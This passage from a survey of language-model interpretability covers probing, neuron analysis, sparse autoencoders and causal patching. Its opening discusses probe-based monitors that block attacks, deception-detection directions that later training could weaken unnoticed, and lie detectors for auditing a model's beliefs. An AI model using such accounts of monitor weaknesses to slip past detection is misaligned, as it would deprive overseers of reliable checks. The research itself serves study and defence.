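An operator who wants to block attacks needs a probe that scores attacks high and everything else low, whether the answer is already in the activations or the probe computes part of it. The Gemini probes contain layers of neurons and several attention heads, and Hewitt and Liang would have been suspicious of that much capacity. For monitoring, it is an advantage as long as the probe works on new data.

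The worry about shortcuts has become more serious, though, because a monitor that relies on particular words can lock out security students for writing "exploit", whereas a part-of-speech probe that memorises words would only lead to a mistaken paper. Kramár and colleagues' innocent questions about security are in effect a control task for monitors, since they use words similar to those in an attack but have the opposite label. The simple probe flagged 11% of them. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, which suggests that the probe partly detects the topic.

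Whether the model uses the information a probe detects hardly matters if the probe is only a filter. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that a direction can detect deception without controlling it, and such a direction is still useful for detection. But if the model doesn't depend on the direction, later training could weaken the signal without visibly changing the model's behaviour. *Scaling Trends* provides the one reassuring result, though it is narrow. Its probe's performance hardly changed when the probe was retrained on a model that had been through further training.

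The arguments of 2019 to 2021 concerned probes as explanations, so the objection applies in full when someone cites a probe to explain what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors contribute something to an audit, from a strong hope, that they could support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as a claim that, with at least 95% probability, a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible but the strong one well out of reach.

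Researchers who use probes for that purpose still run control tasks, and have adapted them to questions Hewitt and Liang didn't consider. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses their original method for parts of speech, and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) applies random labels to BERT and a Llama-type model. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could rely on a token's position in the reasoning, so the control shuffles labels among tokens at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat that control. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned random answers to questions about images and found selectivity above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer, but below 10 at the position that was supposed to hold its intermediate visual reasoning.

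Some probing results are as hard to interpret as they were in 2019. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity throughout training for two properties of parse trees in Pythia models, meaning that random labels tied to words were easier to predict than the real ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does not use control tasks. Its probes count characters in words, and memorising words would not help them because none of the test words appear in the training data.

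*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes with hidden layers to recover an object's colour from the activations of six models. In every model, the right answer was among the probe's ten best guesses at least 82% of the time. But probes trained on control labels did as well or better, so all six apparent successes were false positives.

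## Neurons, sparse features and the return to neurons

A linear probe reads a property from hundreds of numbers at once. Some researchers hoped instead to find a single number in the model that stands for a single thing. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation. By 2023, many people studying language models considered most neurons unreadable and were training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find more readable units. In late 2026, several groups argued that the neurons had been readable all along.

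### The sentiment neuron and its successors

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 hidden units tracked sentiment, although the network was trained without sentiment labels. A classifier using only that unit labelled 92.3% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for one using all the units. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network generate positive or negative reviews, so the unit also had a causal effect on the output.

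Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, searched for such units systematically. They trained a linear probe with weights $\theta$ to predict labels such as parts of speech, and added two penalties to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The $\lambda_1$ term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on few units. The $\lambda_2$ term spreads weight across units that carry the same information, so the probe does not pick one of them arbitrarily. Dalvi and colleagues then ranked the units by the size of their weights.

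Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) searched for important neurons without using labels in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They assumed that separately trained models learn similar things, so they ranked neurons by how strongly their activations correlated with those of a neuron in another model. Erasing the highest-ranked neurons hurt translation more than erasing the lowest-ranked ones. Changing individual neurons' activations sometimes altered the tense of a translation, but worked less well for gender.

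All three studies used recurrent networks, in which a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately. Researchers who moved on to BERT often kept the word "neuron" but applied it to the 768 entries of a hidden state, where no such function acts on each entry separately.

That may partly explain a result in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron and looked for what they had in common. The top sentences from one dataset often shared a clear pattern, but those from another dataset shared an equally clear, unrelated pattern. Each dataset covers a narrow part of English, so its top sentences show only what most activates the neuron within that part. Arbitrary combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test every interpretation on several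 datasets.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2022) criticised probe-based rankings of neurons. Researchers usually evaluated a ranking with the same probe that had produced it, so a strong probe could make a poor ranking look good. Antverg and Belinkov evaluated rankings separately from the probes that produced them, and also tried ranking neurons without a probe, by how much their average activation differed between classes. They then changed the neurons' activations and found that the neurons that best encoded a property were not necessarily the ones the model used.

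### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers found a different problem in image models, where some neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things. One of these polysemantic neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used small artificial networks to develop an explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing the features as overlapping directions.

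Suppose a layer has two neurons and must record whether a text is in French, whether it is a contract, and whether it is about cricket. Three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart, will do:

$$f_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A French text with neither of the other properties produces the activations $x = f_1$. The next layer can detect each feature by taking the dot product of $x$ with that feature's direction, which gives 1 for French and −½ for the other two. Replacing the negative values with zero leaves only French. A French contract produces $f_1 + f_2$, and the three dot products are ½, ½ and −1. The layer still detects the right two features, but at half strength. A French contract about cricket produces $f_1+f_2+f_3 = (0,0)$, the same activations as a text with none of the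 three properties.

The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. The scheme also makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The second neuron has an activation of 0.87 for contracts and −0.87 for cricket, so someone studying it alone would conclude that it responds to two unrelated topics. A larger space of 768 dimensions has only 768 perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, so it can hold many more features with little interference between any two.

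However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways this can happen. For example, two features in the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ fit into two dimensions without overlap, but both neurons respond to both features.

In 2023, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for both kinds of neuron in language models with probes that could use only $k$ neurons. Setting $k=1$ picks out the single best neuron for a property, much as Dalvi and colleagues had done by ranking weights. Some neurons seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether a text is in French, but the models spread other properties over several polysemantic neurons.

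### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, the researcher needs to find the directions. An SAE tries to do this by rewriting each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = z\, W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

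Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_j$ is that feature's strength on this input. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat x$. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this second term, an SAE with more features than $x$ has entries could copy every input by using every feature slightly. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers must also limit the length of the rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$, or the SAE could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening the rows to compensate. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features.

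This loss does not depend on what the features mean, so it can favour the wrong dictionary. In the example above, writing a French contract as $f_1 + f_2$ gives a penalty of 2. But $f_1 + f_2$ has length 1, so a dictionary with a separate feature for French contracts would reduce the penalty to 1. If French contracts are common enough, training will favour the combined feature. SAEs trained on real models have a related fault called feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" may fail to respond to "short" because a feature for that particular word already covers it.

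### From word vectors to GPT-4

The technique is much older than its use on large models. Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of work on sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field on vision. NLP researchers were using the idea by 2012, when Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell learned word vectors with few non-zero entries so that people could interpret them. Faruqui and colleagues turned ordinary word vectors into longer, sparse ones in 2015. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the senses of ambiguous words such as "tie", and Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. In 2021, two years before SAEs became popular, Olshausen worked with Yun, Chen and LeCun to interpret BERT's hidden states using dictionary learning.

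Two papers made SAEs popular in 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) trained them on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found features for DNA sequences and legal text, among others. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) used small Pythia models. Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models. In 2024, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large collection of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, now also lists collections for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

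These SAEs lost a lot of information, so replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction made the model's predictions worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a single SAE usually made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. OpenAI's estimate for GPT-4 was about a tenth. Bushnaq suspected that many people missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in loss can look small even when it is equivalent to a large cut in a good model's training.

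### Simple baselines and dead salmon

The features looked meaningful, but the heat maps from guided backpropagation had too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding check in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, then had a language model describe each feature and predict from the description when it would be active. The predictions were about as accurate as those for trained transformers. A transformer with random weights still represents different words differently, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words, and such features are easy to describe. Their accuracy therefore can't be used to tell whether a feature reflects anything the model learned, though SAEs may still find different features in trained and random transformers.

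Researchers also tested SAEs against simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on ordinary activations for 113 classification tasks. It included conditions in which ready-made features ought to help, such as few labelled examples, many wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAEs did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage over the baselines.

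In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe on the ordinary activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. A probe limited to one SAE feature did not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the data but did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. The team made SAEs a lower priority. Nanda, who leads the team, still considers them useful for finding hypotheses that researchers would not have thought of.

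*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) made the most detailed comparison with random baselines. It first tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions, some of which were used far more often than others. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, which keeps exactly $k$ features for each input, recovered 43%.

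For real activations from Gemma and Llama models, they froze parts of the SAE at random values or stopped them from moving far. In one baseline, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The scores they report for fully trained SAEs and the baselines are close:

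| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained SAE | Baseline with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An SAE can still learn a good deal within the limit of 0.8. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a meaningful direction perpendicular to it, then $0.8r + 0.6f$ is within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the smaller Gemma model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Baselines whose directions could not move at all were also competitive, though their encoder, which decides when each feature is active, could still learn. The comparison casts more doubt on the measures than on SAEs, but people had relied on these measures as evidence that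 SAEs worked.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, see a general problem here. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues list cases where saliency methods, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of random networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a margin of uncertainty, and testing it against a specific alternative hypothesis. The analogy is imperfect because a random transformer does process its input, unlike the salmon, but it still fits the evidence well. NLP researchers who had run control tasks on their probes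 would have found the advice familiar.

Researchers still use SAEs when they don't know in advance what to look for. Anthropic used them to study Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but reported in June 2026 that they were unwieldy on transcripts. An SAE works on one token at a time, so even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording. Anthropic has experimented with first averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation.

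### Why neurons had looked so bad

Superposition was the main argument against using neurons as the unit of analysis, and experiments in which neurons did worse than SAE features seemed to confirm it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the comparison had been unfair. Earlier studies had often used the entries of the feed-forward layer's output as "neurons", but the actual neurons are the values $n_u$ inside the layer. The output entries are no more special than the entries of a hidden state.

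Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice between verbs such as "is" and "are", kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. With neurons, which are the values inside a layer, they needed about a hundredth as many units as with the layer's outputs. SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons until the researchers replaced integrated gradients with a more accurate way of estimating each unit's effect. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Agreement is a simple task, and the sentences followed templates, but neurons also did well without the matched pairs of sentences that such studies normally use.

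Neurons in newer models also differ from BERT's. Most current models multiply two quantities to get each neuron's activation:

$$n_u = \operatorname{SiLU}(p)\, q, \qquad p = x\cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u, \quad q = x\cdot w^{\text{up}}_u$$

SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $p$ for large positive ones. For large $p$, therefore,

$$n_u \approx pq = \tfrac14\big[(p+q)^2 - (p-q)^2\big]$$

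The activation is strongly positive when $x$ points along $w^{\text{gate}}_u + w^{\text{up}}_u$ and strongly negative when it points along $w^{\text{gate}}_u - w^{\text{up}}_u$. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so one neuron can detect two different things, one through positive activations and the other through negative ones. A researcher who ignores the sign will see the neuron as polysemantic even if each sign has a single clear meaning.

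In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and kept only the strongest activations. They compared these units with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Many transcoder features were copies of individual neurons. In late layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, these copies made up 37% of the transcoder features and accounted for 83% of all feature activations.

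They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the smallest transcoders, which had about 32,000 features, about 9,800 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With about a million features, only 22,000 had a match. The comparison follows a similar idea to Bau and colleagues' 2019 assumption that what matters should recur across training runs, and here the recurring features were often ordinary neurons.

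The comparison did not favour neurons on everything:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons did better, after training one linear correction to the layer's output |
| Reconstructing the layer's output | Transcoders did better |
| Classifying text with a few units | Neurons did as well or better against all eight transcoders tested |
| Detecting a particular two-word phrase | The chosen transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, the chosen neuron in almost none |
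| Coherence of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Coherence over the whole range of activations | Transcoders did better |

The two-word phrases also expose a weakness in the classification test. A probe using neurons detected them almost perfectly, with a mean AUC of 0.988, even though the chosen neurons were most active on something else. For the colour red, three neurons with mixed meanings were active, while transcoder features combined two to four neurons and had clearer meanings. Transcoder features that copied neurons were also rare in early layers. Transcoders can therefore add something to what neurons show, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much of it the model itself represents.

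### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the original evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on OpenAI's Circuits project, which made polysemantic neurons famous. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing it across unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

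He thinks the last layer of InceptionV1 is hard to interpret because of its architecture and weak interpretation tools. He trained versions with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also varied the model's size by a factor of 300. Neurons in smaller models covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, which larger models split among several neurons. If superposition were the cause, single neurons in the smaller models should have responded to unrelated things.

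He argues that most of what still looks polysemantic comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from its original one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who looked at the neuron only after training would probably think its meanings were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one sign (positive or negative) of a neuron's activation. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. Earlier figures were much lower. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate how interpretable the neurons in their one-layer model were, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about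 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90% figure preliminary, and notes that the figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one accepts as a single job. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because the neuron moved from one to the other in small steps, then "a single job" covers neurons that earlier researchers would have called polysemantic. The training history does show that the grouping was not arbitrary, which is relevant to whether superposition caused it. But predicting when the neuron will be active requires a list of all its offshoots, whatever their history.

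### Describing neurons well enough to predict them

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The paper tested three ways neurons might prove intractable.

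Neurons seem to matter little when they are barely active, so a description of their strong activations may capture most of what they do. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

A neuron might also do too many different things. To check this, they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron in different contexts and which later neurons use its output in those contexts. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

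Finally, descriptions in words can be specific enough to predict when a neuron activates. Research agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which Tigges and colleagues gave to another language model. Using only the description, that model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

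The 95% is the least impressive of these numbers because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would pass this test even if the neuron responded to any mountain resort. The synthetic texts are better evidence because they test the description on inputs that were not used to write it.

### Reading a neuron from its output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached neurons from the other end. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, they studied what a neuron contributes to a model's output, rather than only what activates it. Whatever the text, a neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, $w^{\text{out}}_u$, to the residual stream. To interpret this vector, they used the J-lens, a tool from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.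 It measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averages this over many texts as a matrix $J_\ell$, and converts the result into a score for each token:

$$\text{scores}_u = w^{\text{out}}_u\, J_\ell\, W_U$$

One neuron in layer 28 of a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its only effect on the output is to raise the score of "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

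Shone and Dunlap answered three objections to studying models through their neurons. First, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Second, neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, so layers do not each use a separate encoding. Third, making a model forget a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

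The 1% refers to what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, so a neuron can still help with quite different subjects on different occasions. For the "John" neuron, those subjects share only a name. Whether that neuron has one meaning depends on whether the goal is to explain the next word or the knowledge behind it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and J-lens scores usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Their advantage over SAEs is that they are already part of the model, so there is no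 dictionary to train.

### Objections to the new evidence

Goodfire's figures on sparsity all came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell with model size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The smallest of these models has about as many neurons in total as the smaller BERT. The largest needs roughly 4,600 in each of its 62 layers for a single token. The number kept also rose with size in Qwen3, OLMo and Granite, though much less steeply in Granite.

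Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including it, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens as when the router did, so part of the apparent selectivity may come from the grouping. Neither result shows that neurons lack clear meanings, which is a separate question from how many are active, but a complete account of one prediction in a large model would still be very long. The 2.9% figure may also be less modest than it sounds, for the reason Bushnaq gave about SAEs.

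Evidence from image models also suggests that neurons are a poor choice. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata's argument about old architectures might explain this, but findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

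Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where many layers share limited space, but not in the neurons, because interference in both places would create too much noise. If so, both sides would be partly right, since neurons could be readable while hidden states still needed something like an SAE. This is a conjecture, but it fits the experience of BERT-era researchers, who had most trouble with entries of hidden states.

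### What the new work took from the BERT era

Little of the research in this revival refers to earlier NLP work on single neurons. Cammarata opens by summarizing the history through image models and work at OpenAI and Anthropic. In their introduction, Tigges and colleagues discuss the sentiment neuron and cite research on feed-forward neurons in BERT that help recall facts, but their account of earlier neuron research leaves out Dalvi, Bau, Bolukbasi, and Antverg and Belinkov. Shone and Dunlap do cite Bolukbasi and colleagues' work as one reason researchers abandoned neurons.

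The newer researchers have nevertheless addressed much of Antverg and Belinkov's criticism. Arora and colleagues rank neurons with one method and test the ranking separately, by intervening on the original model. Tigges and colleagues likewise judge neurons by how the rest of the network uses them, rather than by what a probe can extract from them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' objection is harder to dismiss, because the texts that activate a neuron depend on the dataset, even though the output vector that Shone and Dunlap interpret does not. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) made much the same point about Goodfire's results, without citing the BERT paper, and asked for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model can learn only from its prompt. Descriptions based on ordinary text are least reliable on such inputs, which are where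 safety researchers most need to know what a neuron will do.

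## Causal interventions and circuits

Researchers mostly intervene on a model's activations to find out which parts affect the output and how those parts work together, since knowing what a neuron or feature responds to does not show this. NLP researchers had worked out the main kinds of intervention by 2021. Researchers then used them to look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour.

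### Correcting a network through its probe

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a recurrent network chose between singular and plural verbs when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the network's activations. In sentences where the network later chose the wrong verb, the number information in its activations was often already faulty at the subject.

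So they stopped the network just after the subject, measured the probe's error $E$ against the right answer, and moved the activations slightly in the direction that reduced it:

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", it had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the change it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one. This showed that the network used something along the direction the probe had found. The method can't be used to improve a model, because the researchers had to supply the right answer.

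### Causal mediation analysis

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied causal mediation analysis to language models. This method separates a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effect through another variable, called the mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The aspirin is then the mediator. In the language model study, the treatment was a change to the input, and the mediator was a neuron or attention head.

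They used it to study gender bias. In their example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio $y$ of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93. For a mediator $z$, the two partial effects are

$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1$$

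The first entry in each bracket is the word in the sentence, and the second shows which sentence supplied the mediator's value. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves "nurse" in the sentence but gives one component, the mediator, the value it would have had for "man". Any change in the output must then come through that component. The researcher can run the model with and without this change on the same sentence, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time.

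Vig and colleagues found that in the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing the attention of 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. They found no such concentration in a model with random weights, so training produced it. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed by only 0.7% to 11.3% from the effect of changing them all at once, so the heads worked mostly independently in this case.

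### Testing whether a model follows an algorithm

Mediation analysis identifies which components affect a model's output, but not what they represent. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) instead starts with an algorithm that BERT might be following. If someone owns a pug, they own a dog. Negation reverses the inference, so someone who does not own a dog does not own a pug. A program can therefore solve such problems by working out how the two words are related and reversing the relation if the sentence contains "not".

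If one of BERT's vectors stores the relation between the words, replacing it with the same vector from another problem should change BERT's answer exactly when the algorithm predicts. The paper calls this swap an interchange intervention. Probes recovered the relation with high selectivity at 34 of the 36 places tested, so they could not show which one BERT used. The researchers then ran about seven million swaps at the most promising place, one for every pair of problems. The largest group they found in which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted contained 98 problems, about 4% of the dataset. A group that large was extremely unlikely to arise by chance, but it covered only a small part of what BERT could do.

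Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a general method. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables, matches each variable to a location in the network, and checks that swaps have the same effect in both. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $s = x + y$ and stores the result at location $L$. Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher runs it again, but replaces the activation at $L$ with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In general, for any two inputs $a$ and $a'$,

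$$N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C^{\,s \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

where $N$ is the network and $C$ the algorithm. The equation has to hold for all pairs, because a single swap can mislead. In this very example, the output would also be 12 if $L$ stored $y + z$, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12.

Geiger and colleagues tested BERT and a recurrent network on a difficult set of logical inferences. BERT got 88% right, and its internal structure partly matched that of an algorithm for the task. The recurrent network got 46% right and showed no such match.

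### Activation patching in numbers

These experiments replace an activation with the one from another input, which most researchers now call activation patching. Suppose a GPT-style model has to continue "The film was not good. The review is". The researcher records the score of "negative" minus the score of "positive" before the softmax, called the logit difference. It is 4 for this clean input and −2 for a corrupted input with "very" in place of "not". The researcher then runs the corrupted input again, but gives one attention head the activation it had on the clean input, and the logit difference becomes 1:

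$$\text{indirect effect} = 1 - (-2) = 3, \qquad \text{share restored} = \frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = \frac12$$

So this head restores half the effect. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), normalising the logit difference like this is standard practice. But the result depends on the scale. If "negative" and "positive" are the only options, the three logit differences correspond to probabilities of 98%, 12% and 73% for "negative", and the head restores 71% of the effect on probability. Zhang and Nanda (2024) examined such choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* because researchers used many variants and had little agreement on which to use.

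The direction of the patch also affects the result. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one of them in the corrupted run repairs the behaviour, while corrupting one in the clean run does no harm. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues that every patching study has measured a component's own effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model, and that this interaction can hide components the task needs. Vig and colleagues found little interaction among the heads they studied, but later work on other behaviours found a great deal.

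### Where GPT stores a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for facts in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually got the answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its value from the first run. They repeated this for each token and layer.

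Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

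They tested this by rewriting facts. They treated the second weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a memory that returns a value vector when multiplied by a key vector. Let $k_*$ be the key for the Space Needle and $v_*$ a value that makes the model answer "Paris". Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), inserts the new pair while disturbing other memories as little as possible:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

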